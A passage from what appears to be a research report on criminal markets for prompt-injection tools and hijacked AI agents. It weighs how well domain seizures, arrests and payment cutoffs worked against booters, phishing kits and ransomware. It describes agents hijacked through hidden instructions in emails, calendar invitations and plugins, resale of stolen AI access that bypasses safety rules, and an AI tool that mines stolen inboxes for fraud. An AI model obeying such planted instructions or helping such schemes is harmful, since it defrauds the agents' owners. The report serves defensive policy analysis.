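| Generators of hostile content | Phishing kits | People who already send phishing emails | Many inboxes with useful agents, and attacks that work predictably |
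| Paid placement of malicious plugins | Pay-per-install services | Owners of infostealers and other malware | Listings that stay up long enough to justify a fee |
| Resale of access to hijacked agents | Infostealer logs and access brokers | Invoice fraudsters and extortionists | Lasting access, and a reliable description of what the agent can do |
| Testing of lures against popular agents | Private antivirus checks | Sellers of injections and experienced phishing gangs | A way to test hosted agents without showing the lure to their developers |
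| Full services that share the proceeds | Ransomware-as-a-service | Affiliates who can choose targets but lack the tools | A stage of the payment that the developer controls |

Of the five products, only generators of hostile content are known to have been advertised, in the ads Proofpoint found. They are also among the easiest to build, because the seller can leave everything after the writing to the customer. DEV-1101's first year shows what real demand might look like. The seller raised prices repeatedly as the number of users grew, which paid for full-time work on the kit. Customers at first needed the seller's help to set up a page that kept out automated scanners, but the seller later built it into the product. If hostile-content generators were doing as well, their sellers would probably be raising the $150 price and making similar improvements.

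Paid placement would require less of the buyer, who would not need to know anything about agents. The seller would get a plugin into a registry, persuade people to install it and charge for each computer that ran the customer's malware. Criminals have already put malware in fake AI skills and in packages for the OpenClaw agent, but the known cases look like groups distributing their own programs, with no sign that they sold space to others. Reviews like those ClawHub introduced would make such a service less reliable, although many registries have accepted plugins without checking them.

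Resale of access could start with very little advertising. Sophos describes two unknown sellers, "CyberThreat" and "VOLTIC", who offered AI keys and access to models. Both quickly attracted interest, and other forum members vouched for them. Potential customers still had to ask each other for help with basic setup, so a seller who made access simple could have an advantage. But these sellers offered the use of a model, whereas a buyer of hijacked agents would also want to know whose inbox an agent could read.

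Some buyers might not care whose agent they got. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools to assemble* (2026) reports that nine popular AI tools could become part of massive botnets. A criminal who controlled thousands of agents could rent them out in bulk and replace any that stopped working, avoiding one of the main problems with selling access to a particular company's agent. The article describes what attackers could do, so it is not evidence that anyone has rented out such a network.

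A lure-testing service would mostly serve other criminals who sell or send injections. The strongest evidence of demand is the forum member who wondered in 2025 whether bots would process an attack, and who might have paid to find out. Legitimate software could meet this demand first, because companies need to test their own agents, and any tool that does this well could also help a criminal, as Evilginx did.

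Full services that share the proceeds would probably come last, because nobody has yet shown that hijacking ordinary people's agents brings in a regular income, and there is no standard way to turn the results into cash. With ransomware, CryptoLocker had already shown that encrypting files could make money before CTB-Locker went on sale, and gangs could hand their bitcoin to specialist launderers, who charged around 2.5%.

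Generators were the first products to be advertised, but access or plugin placement is more likely to be the first to attract many returning customers. Both could be useful to criminals who already buy passwords or pay to spread malware, and who might never think of themselves as hijacking agents.

### Published forecasts

In an unusually specific forecast from July 2026, Proofpoint expects organisations to see hidden instructions in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements "in upcoming months". It also expects more criminals to attack AI systems once there is a more developed range of applications to target. It doesn't predict how many criminals will buy the tools.

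Other forecasts are less specific. In April 2026, Google said only that more and better attempts would come in the near future. In May, Darktrace said that criminals "may" try to manipulate AI systems through everyday emails as companies adopt agents. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets once companies automate their work with agents, but give no date. David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed, which is a forecast about the weakness rather than about how many criminals will make money from it.

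People sometimes make these forecasts stronger when they repeat them. Last Week in AI (2026) took the 32% rise in malicious cases that Google reported as confirmation that attackers were probing working AI systems "at scale", and said rapid escalation was expected. But Google had searched an archive of web pages and found mostly pranks and other low-skill attempts. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, likewise begins by saying criminals are increasingly "selling" injection tools, although Proofpoint had seen only advertisements.

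ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) gives organisations six months to prepare for criminals who use AI models. In its main example, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude to look for targets, and Claude directed the attacker to a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed. This attacker did not hijack an agent, so the case is weak evidence about whether anyone will sell hijacked agents.

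Earlier forecasters often predicted correctly what would happen but not when. The relay phishing that Schneier predicted appeared only a year later, but the boom that Gaffan predicted took more than 14 years. Young and Yung foresaw that extortionists would demand electronic money, and for years they met critics who thought no victim would ever pay. About nine years before CryptoLocker, a reviewer found their 2004 book on the subject of "little practical use" to people who seriously studied malware.

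Proofpoint's forecast will be easier to check. If security companies have found no such calendar invitations outside tests by the middle of 2027, its timing will have been wrong. Even then, the history of relay phishing suggests the advertised tools could find a market years later.

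## What takedowns, seizures and arrests achieved

If injection tools find customers, police and technology companies will probably treat the sellers as they have treated sellers of other criminal services, by seizing web addresses and servers, arresting the people they can reach and warning the rest. The authorities usually announce how many domains they seized or how many suspects they arrested. These numbers measure effort, and a seller who registers a new domain the next morning may lose very little.

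A more useful measure is the number of attacks before and after the operation, preferably counted by somebody who took no part in it. Recovery time shows how long the effect lasted. The number of active sellers shows whether any gave up, and a rise in prices suggests that buyers have fewer sellers to choose from. Displacement is harder to measure. Customers may move to another seller or another kind of attack, so the number of victims can stay the same after a service disappears.

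*Infrastructure and influence*, a study of police action against booters, notes that little research has evaluated interventions against cybercrime. Booters are the best-measured case because outsiders can record the traffic their attacks send.

### Separating an effect from the usual ups and downs

Booter attacks vary with school holidays, and they grew by about 1% a week between 2016 and 2019. A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse these changes with the effect of a police operation, so researchers try to separate them using interrupted time-series analysis. They fit a model with a long-term trend and a term for each season to predict how many attacks would normally occur each week. They add another term for the weeks after an intervention and test whether attacks fell significantly below the prediction.

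Researchers have modelled the expected number of booter attacks as e^(baseline + trend + season + effect). An effect of −0.393 therefore multiplies the number otherwise expected by e^−0.393, or about 0.675, a fall of 32%. The method can't rule out that something else in the same weeks caused the fall.

### Booters

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, using data from decoys that looked like the badly configured computers from which booters bounce traffic at their victims. They checked the decoys' figures against the running totals that booters publish to impress customers, and both fell at the same times. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied two later waves of seizures with four sets of attack data. They also ran the web page to which police redirected visitors from the seized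 sites.

The last column of the table shows each fall multiplied by its duration, so a 30% fall lasting ten weeks would count as three weeks' worth of attacks.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
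| Seizure of Webstresser, with arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 15 domains, with three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 49 domains, with arrests, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

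The most effective intervention in the table was also one of the cheapest. HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, had a section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed it after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers then had more trouble finding a booter that worked. The closure may not explain the whole effect, because Israeli police had arrested vDOS's alleged operators seven weeks earlier, and police in several countries arrested 34 people that December in an operation against booter customers.

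Court cases had no consistent effect. The 40% fall after the Mirai sentencing is the largest in the table, but it varied greatly between countries and other events may have contributed. A two-year sentence for the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, produced no detectable fall. Collier and colleagues also started with the falls and then looked for events to explain them. There were about a dozen candidate events in less than three years, so one or two of the matches could be coincidence.

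Webstresser was the biggest booter when police seized it, but the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. The seizures of December 2018 changed the market more, closing two of the three largest booters and leaving the third with about 60% of the business. RIPE Labs' *DDoS Hide and Seek* reports that one seized booter had a spare domain ready, and that the new site was among the million most popular on the web within three days.

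Nobody has properly measured the effect of arrests alone, because police usually combined them with seizures. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work, though an operator in custody can't reopen the service the next day.

The evidence on warning advertisements is better than the evidence on the worldwide seizures because it includes a comparison group, the United States. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show warnings to young people in Britain who searched for booters. British attacks almost stopped growing, while American attacks grew slightly faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but British attacks began to rise again a few months after it ended, and Vu and colleagues report mixed results from later campaigns elsewhere in Europe.

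The advertisements probably worked because many newcomers thought booters were legal, but someone looking for a tool to steal a company's spreadsheets probably knows that doing so is illegal.

### Why the booters came back

The December 2022 operation took down 48 booters, about half of those then working. Twenty-five returned, typically within a day. A second wave in May 2023 took down 11, and all of them returned. The median time from registering a new domain to reopening fell from eight hours after the first wave to two after the second.

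Booters that reopened under new domains got 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, even though most of the new names were nearly the same as the old ones. But total attacks recovered within about six weeks, as new small booters set up and some customers perhaps changed methods. The two largest booters had survived both waves of takedowns.

Even the six-week fall may be partly due to Christmas. Vu and colleagues' models put the first wave's effect at a fall of between 13% and 43%, depending on the dataset. Two of the four datasets also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. In one, the fall was 37% that year and 39% after the seizures, and in the other it was 18% and 16%. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

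### Attacks on shared infrastructure

Booters are mostly small businesses that can move quickly. Larger criminal operations have sometimes depended on infrastructure that was harder to replace.

In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several of the largest botnets for sending spam. Email security companies measured a drop in spam of around two thirds almost overnight. A few days later McColo briefly regained a connection, and the operators of one botnet used it to move their control servers to Russia. Spam returned to its old level after about four months. If it recovered at a steady rate, the disconnection prevented nearly six weeks' worth of spam. None of the booter interventions prevented as many weeks' worth of attacks.

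McColo was a chokepoint because so many spammers used the same host. They could spread across other hosts afterwards, so the same action would be less effective a second time.

Police did more lasting damage to Emotet, malware that spread by email and gave other gangs access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 an international operation took over its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people. The infected computers now connected to police servers, so the authorities could send them an update, which removed the malware in April. Security researchers saw Emotet return in November, after about ten months, on computers already infected with another program, Trickbot.

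Lumma, an infostealer that criminals rented by subscription, recovered much faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 Lumma domains, and American authorities seized its control panel. The security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was close to normal again within about two months. That autumn, somebody published personal details of Lumma's alleged operators, apparently as part of a criminal feud. Activity then fell, and customers moved to rival infostealers, including StealC.

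Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, reports that Europol and national police forces acted against StealC and two other malware services, SocGholish and Amadey, in June 2026. They froze money and servers and cleaned infected websites. The authorities say they recovered 27 million credentials, but the thieves may still have copies. The main benefit is that police can warn the owners.

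### Exposing the customers

Police also try to make criminals distrust the services they use. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the website of LockBit, then the leading ransomware gang, and used it to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that police had their details. Police listed 194 affiliates by nickname and revealed that LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In May they named the man they believed to be LockBit's leader.

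Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back online a week after the takeover. Three months later, the agency said that only 69 affiliates were still active and that monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Those are the authorities' own figures, and they cover only one gang. Outsiders' counts of victims on leak sites reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, with other gangs listing the most victims. The operation seems to have badly damaged LockBit without reducing ransomware for long.

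Two months after the LockBit takeover, police shut down LabHost, which rented phishing pages by subscription. They arrested 37 people and messaged about 800 users, telling them how much they had paid and which pages they had used. LabHost's customers were much more like the unskilled buyers of a commodity service than LockBit's affiliates were, so the messages may have frightened more of them into stopping. But the main published figures come from the police and count arrests and accounts, so they don't show how many customers later rented another kit.

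### Tycoon 2FA and the problem of moving customers

Phishing services provide the best recent evidence on displacement, although nearly all of that evidence comes from companies that fight phishing. In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, which rented out fake Microsoft login pages, and police later arrested its alleged developer. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says that Tycoon 2FA probably became popular because of the action against RaccoonO365 and Caffeine, an earlier service.

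That can be only part of the explanation. By mid-2025, before the RaccoonO365 seizure, Tycoon already accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, according to the company's *Defending the gates* (2026).

On 4 March 2026 Microsoft seized 330 of Tycoon's domains under an American court order, while police in six European countries seized other infrastructure. Microsoft identified a main developer, believed to be in Pakistan, but nobody announced an arrest. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the security company saw daily activity fall to 25% of its earlier level for two days and then return to normal. Tycoon's methods hadn't changed, and some of its old servers were still running.

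Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* also describes an increase in the weeks after the seizure. But Tycoon had already declined among the customers Okta could see, from 11,199 attempts in July 2025 to 885 in the month before the seizure.

Microsoft's monthly figures make it hard to credit the seizure with much effect at first. Messages linked to Tycoon fell 54% in January, rose 44% in February and fell 15% in March. That left March's volume at 56% of December's, higher than January's 46%, even though Tycoon's domains were gone for most of March. Microsoft suggests that January's fall may have been partly due to its action against RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers that many Tycoon customers used to send their emails. The holidays may also have contributed, and volumes had already dropped sharply in December.

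Later figures suggest the takedown was more effective than it first appeared. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), Tycoon's share of phishing sites that hide behind a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out automated visitors) fell from 41% in March to 12% in June. The web-security company Cloudflare had forced Tycoon off its network, and Microsoft concludes that most of Tycoon's old customers hadn't followed it to its new servers. CrowdStrike's early findings and Microsoft's later ones could both be right, since a service can reopen within days and still lose its customers over the next few months.

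Barracuda's *Tycoon 2FA didn’t die* (2026) shows where some of them may have gone. The email-security company found more activity from two established rivals, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, and from newcomers such as Sneaky 2FA. Tycoon's tools and techniques had also spread to competing kits. Tycoon lost its lead, but SecurityWeek, using Barracuda's data, reports that attacks using Tycoon and its three main rivals rose from roughly 20 million to over 23 million after the disruption.

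### Action against AI-related services

The closest precedent for a case against sellers of hijacked agents is Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, a group that sold access to stolen AI accounts. The group collected customers' exposed keys for Microsoft's AI service, then supplied buyers with software for using the keys and bypassing the service's safety rules. Buyers used the models to make illicit content, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

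Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. Investigators gathered evidence about the group from the website. In response to the lawsuit, members speculated about who would be named, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

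Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 was civil, so the company could act without waiting for arrests. It could also cancel the stolen keys itself, because they worked only on its service. Microsoft reported that the seizure had disrupted the group, but the group's customers could find other resellers, and the wider trade in stolen AI access was much larger by late 2026.

EvilTokens, a more recent service that used AI to attack people's inboxes, launched in February 2026 and charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that customers used device code phishing to trick victims into approving a login. An AI assistant then searched the stolen inbox for invoices and payment discussions, identified the staff who could move money and suggested whom to impersonate.

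Somebody has to work out what a stolen inbox is worth. According to Microsoft, that took days or weeks, and EvilTokens reduced it to minutes. If a seller can automate that step, an unskilled buyer also has a much better chance of making money from a hijacked email assistant. However, EvilTokens reached more than 12,000 inboxes without needing to hijack an email assistant.

In September Microsoft disrupted EvilTokens by seizing 50 websites and disabling 150 other domains, with help from OpenAI. London police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, and released them on bail while the investigation continued. EvilTokens had relied on several commercial AI models and ordinary hosting and cloud services, which gave investigators more places to act. All the published figures on the 
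size of EvilTokens come from Microsoft, and they don't show what its customers did after the disruption.

Microsoft has kept up a fast pace of takedowns. Greig counts the EvilTokens case as the 40th court-authorised disruption by its Digital Crimes Unit. Three weeks later, Microsoft acted against YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, three phishing services used by Chinese criminals. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that the three services had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January. After several years of takedowns, that figure could be cited as evidence either for or against their value.

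### A pointless chase, or lasting damage?

APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) compares takedowns to "cutting off several heads on a hydra" because the attackers eventually regain what they lost. RIPE Labs adds that seizing a booter's website leaves in place the misconfigured computers that supply its attack traffic. On this view, the authorities spend months on paperwork to disrupt a seller for a day. Arrests may also help the remaining sellers by removing a competitor.

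Defenders of takedowns reply that sellers can replace a domain more easily than a reputation. Lusthaus found that online criminals depend heavily on a seller's record. Police can make that record less reassuring. Before the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who tried to register. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that they served a larger purpose by making customers wonder whether police also ran the next booter.

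Some evidence suggests that seizures discourage booter operators. Nearly half of the booters seized in the first wave never came back, and one operator offered the source code for sale. On HackForums, people who had once mocked the police as incompetent now talked more about getting arrested. Collier and colleagues found that tedium was driving operators out, and each seizure adds to it because somebody has to rebuild the site and compensate annoyed customers.

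Microsoft says that repeated disruption steadily raises the cost and risk of cybercrime. It gives no data on prices or profits over time to support this, and it reports that criminals switched to Tycoon when other tools disappeared during the same period. If costs were rising across the market, subscription prices should rise or the number of attacks should fall, but Barracuda's figures show more attacks.

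Microsoft's better evidence is that sellers have become harder to reach. Its investigators tried to buy access to Tycoon, but the operator turned them down and wanted an introduction from a trusted intermediary. That precaution also keeps out beginners with no criminal contacts. A service that vets its customers is no longer available to any stranger, although it can still do great harm.

Vu and colleagues don't expect takedowns to stop committed criminals, but they think that turning booter attacks from a mass-market crime into a problem of skilled individuals would be a significant "win". The number of attacks six weeks after a takedown is too narrow a test of that goal, though it is a very good test of whether the takedown helped victims.

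### What police could take from a hijacking service

A seller of hijacked agents would have some of the same weak points as a phishing service, but the attack itself is only text.

| Part of the service | Who could act against it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Website, chat channel and control panel | Courts, domain companies, chat platforms | The seller, who could reopen under a similar name |
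| Customer records | Police who seize the server | Buyers whom police can't identify or reach |
| Servers that receive stolen data or send new orders | Hosting companies, courts | Data already copied |
| Accounts used to test attacks | AI companies | Stolen accounts and downloaded models |
| Malicious plugins | Registries | Copies that people have already installed |
| The wording of an injection | Nobody can seize it, though AI developers can try to block it | Every copy that customers have saved |

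A generator of hostile emails would be the hardest to shut down, because the seller could supply it as a program that runs on the buyer's own computer and keeps working after police seize the shop. Police also couldn't recall messages that customers had already sent, but they might make some of them useless. If an injection tells an agent to send files to a particular address, whoever controls that address can stop the attacker from receiving them, and the attacker can't change the address in an email already delivered.

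Relay phishing is more exposed to takedowns because every login passes through the seller's server. A hijacking service would be similarly exposed if it kept sending agents new orders or sold access to them through a control panel. If police took over its control server, they might be able to tell the hijacked agents to delete the planted instructions, much as they used Emotet's servers to remove it from infected computers. Courts would have to decide whether police may give orders to an agent that could have access to its owner's email and bank account.

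Sellers could avoid much of this by running fewer servers, but their customers would then have to do more of the work themselves, as people who struggled with leaked copies of Zeus did. A hijacking service with updates, support and a simple control panel would attract less skilled customers, but it would also give police more to seize.

Wholesalers could be another weak point. Among booters that supplied attacks to resellers, the ten biggest accounted for 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded at the seized sites. When police took down Webstresser, several smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. If only a few people could write injections that beat the best-defended agents, dozens of apparently separate shops might depend on them. Investigators would need to find those suppliers, because closing the shops one at a time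 would leave the attack available to the next reseller.

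## What cutting off payments achieved

A seller can copy a prompt injection endlessly but still needs a way to take customers' money. Many criminals may depend on the same few banks or payment companies for this, even if they use different websites and servers, so blocking payments there could disrupt many sellers at once.

### The banks behind spam

The clearest evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and worked out who supplied each part of the business. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

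One email advertising Viagra involved suppliers in six countries. Its link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a Chinese server that told browsers where to find the site, and a web server in Brazil. The checkout page was on a machine in Turkey. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a packet arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

The researchers had software visit the links and group similar pages. About 69,000 web domains belonged to just 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and took the payments. The spammers advertised for these programmes and usually earned 30% to 50% of each sale. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, because the card issuer could tell them which bank received the money. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and the payments went to 13 banks. Three of these served the programmes behind more than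 95% of the spam.

That percentage measures advertising, so the banks' share of sales may have been different. It is also based on the assumption that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, though the test purchases found only two exceptions.

A few suppliers are a chokepoint only if they are hard to replace. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could buy one elsewhere for under a dollar. Opening a new account to take card payments required days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. Some middlemen let sellers use their accounts, but the researchers found none who could provide one in less than five days. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

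Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay the banks on this short list for certain types of goods. Most customers were in the West, so their own banks could block the payments even if the seller's bank wouldn't cooperate. Test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when card networks acted

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit and report the sale, and the card network would identify the seller's bank and threaten to fine the bank if it didn't act.

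In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 25 medicine programmes and 15 software programmes for more than two years. They made 429 successful purchases and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme, and compared this with accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint.

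| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints evidently forced medicine sellers to change banks but didn't put them out of business. Software sellers fared much worse. The 38% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 16 accounts, but messages from the sellers support it. In November 2011, one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member declared that the trade was in decline, and a week later wrote that every programme of this kind had closed.

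Two programmes kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products and selling other companies' software. The complaints worked so well because one large software maker pursued every programme and then every new account. A Latvian bank that several programmes used also collapsed in an unrelated scandal at about the same time, so not all of the effect was due to the complaints.

Changing banks was expensive too, and one advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Banks often withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller whose account was closed could forfeit that money, sometimes more than $1 million.

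The medicine sellers tried to keep investigators from placing test orders. Some phoned new customers or demanded a scan of a driving licence, and one began asking for a prescription, but these checks put off real customers too. An advertiser for a programme that required photo identification reported that only about 10% of orders went through. Sellers also disguised their sales by labelling them as groceries or cosmetics. The share of medicine payments with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by the end of the study. Some sellers tried PayPal or bitcoin instead, apparently without much success.

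### PayPal and the booters

The card networks had cut off payments from the public. Sellers of attack tools are paid by other offenders, who may be more willing to put up with an awkward payment method. Karami, Park and McCoy tested this on booters in *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015).

Researchers watched booters' payment pages for about six weeks in the spring of 2014, then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and restricted them. Across the 23 booters they analysed, accounts lasted an average of about eight days before the reports began and about three afterwards. The share of booters unable to take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven booters closed, and the operators of one defunct booter wrote on its front page that PayPal had left them to pay for servers out of their own pockets.

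Karami and colleagues had no comparison group, and booters often close anyway, so some of the seven might have closed without PayPal's intervention. They also didn't measure whether attacks fell. Booter attacks were growing steadily two years later, so any effect on the whole market didn't last.

Most of the remaining booters added other ways to pay, usually bitcoin, but they were reluctant to rely on it. Leaked records from Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only bitcoin, suggest why. Fewer than 2% of its registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that accepted PayPal. Many people may have registered out of curiosity because Lizard Stresser was in the news, but 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal.

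Small sellers had few good alternatives to PayPal. One booter, Asylum Stresser, took 99.4% of its income through PayPal and earned an average of about $2,000 a month. Setting up its own account for card payments could have cost $25,000 to $50,000, more than a year's income.

### What cryptocurrency changed

A card payment passes through the customer's bank, a card network and the seller's bank, and any of them can refuse it. Nobody can close a bitcoin address or reverse a payment to it, so extortionists can collect millions of dollars without finding a bank willing to handle the money.

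Bitcoin keeps a permanent public record of every transfer, so investigators can trace payments from the address in a ransom note. If several addresses contribute to one payment, they probably belong to the same owner. When the money reaches an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, police can ask who owns the account. Chainalysis, which sells such tracing, gathers addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims, according to the security training organisation SANS.

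Exchanges therefore became the new chokepoint. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar, can also freeze them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, by Chainalysis, notes that the issuer Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams and sanctions evasion. But ransomware gangs still mostly use bitcoin, which has no issuer, so the authorities usually have to wait until the gang moves the money to a company that will cooperate. Cooperating platforms froze about 43% of the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026.

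Some exchanges don't cooperate. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange popular with criminals, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three more years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers, Tether froze about $28 million in its wallets, and Garantex suspended its services. American prosecutors said it had handled at least $96 billion since 2019, so the frozen sum was tiny by comparison. A successor, Grinex, soon appeared. The US Treasury sanctioned it that August, saying Garantex employees had created it to get around the earlier measures.

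In May 2025 the US Treasury accused Huione, a Cambodian financial group, of laundering at least $4 billion and proposed barring it from the American banking system. It imposed the ban in October. Huione also had ties to a huge Telegram marketplace where launderers advertised to scammers. Telegram closed the marketplace in May, but many of its merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione had already bought a stake.

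Cryptocurrency laundering kept growing overall. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. The total might have been higher without the action against Garantex and Huione, but criminals clearly had other ways to launder money.

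### Why fewer victims pay ransoms

Ransom payments are a longer record of what happens when criminals find it harder to get money. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $820 million, down 8% from 2024. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the company's figures for the share of victims who paid.

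| Year | Chainalysis's first estimate of ransoms | Its estimate a year later | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $814 million | About $890 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | 28.8% |

The first estimate of ransom payments for each year has later gone up, because investigators keep finding more addresses belonging to gangs. The reported 8% fall compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Comparing the first estimates for both years shows a slight rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) says the 2025 total is likely to approach or exceed $900 million, which could eliminate the fall. The drop from 2023 to 2024 was much larger and remains after revision.

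These totals also include only the payments that Chainalysis can identify. For this reason, Thomson Reuters describes its figure for all illicit cryptocurrency as a minimum.

Some of the sharp fall in the share of victims who pay may come from the way gangs list victims. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. If Chainalysis's percentages refer to those claims, the number of victims who paid fell by about a third, which is a big drop but smaller than the drop in the share. Even that figure would be an overstatement if gangs listed old or invented victims.

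Figures from 2026 suggest that the rate of ransom payment is low. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay. In Coveware's cases, the payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter, to about one in five, but stayed within the usual variation.

*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports similar results from the security company GuidePoint. Half of its 18 clients in negotiations paid in the third quarter of 2025, and about six of 29 did a year later. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but gangs' average income per case, including clients who refused to pay, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. The sample is very small and leans towards severe attacks, but it shows how gangs can get larger ransoms and still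 earn less per victim.

Victims with good backups can refuse to pay because they can restore their own files, and those who have only had data stolen have learned not to trust a promise to delete it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the Cl0p gang used to profit from such promises. In early 2021 the gang exploited a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer product and stole data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter paid, which probably earned Cl0p tens of millions of dollars from an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. Many victims couldn't tell what the thieves had taken and hoped that paying would end the matter. By the time Cl0p ran its fifth such campaign in late 2025, the method had become much less profitable.

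Police probably added to victims' distrust of ransomware gangs when they revealed that LockBit had kept data from victims who paid. Sanctions can also directly discourage victims from paying, since paying a sanctioned group may be illegal. Closing an exchange is a less convincing explanation for why victims refuse to pay. It makes the ransom harder to spend, but a company deciding whether to pay has little reason to care where the gang will cash it out.

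Infosecurity Magazine quotes Chainalysis calling the trend "a major win". Trent is less optimistic and argues that insurance, recovery services and quiet payments have made extortion a durable business. The record number of attacks in the third quarter of 2026 supports Trent so far. However, Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that several well-known organisations rejected large demands.

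With total ransoms roughly flat and 50% more claimed attacks, gangs earned at least a third less from each claimed attack in 2025. They may simply have attacked more companies to make up for it. Getting in was often cheap, as SANS cites an average asking price of about $671 for access to a victim that year. (Rapid7's much higher average for late 2025 came from different forums.)

### Customers' money and victims' money

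Defenders can try to cut off two sources of money for a criminal service. Customers pay the seller, and victims or the wider public provide the income that makes the service worth buying. Exchanges and launderers handle money from both.

| Measure | Whose money it affected | What happened | How criminals responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to card networks | The public's purchases | Most counterfeit software programmes closed; medicine sellers changed banks | False labels and checks on buyers |
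| PayPal's action against booters | Customers' subscriptions | Share unable to take PayPal rose from 20% to 63% | Bitcoin and replacement accounts |
| Seizure of Garantex | Both, when criminals cashed out | The exchange suspended its services | Grinex |
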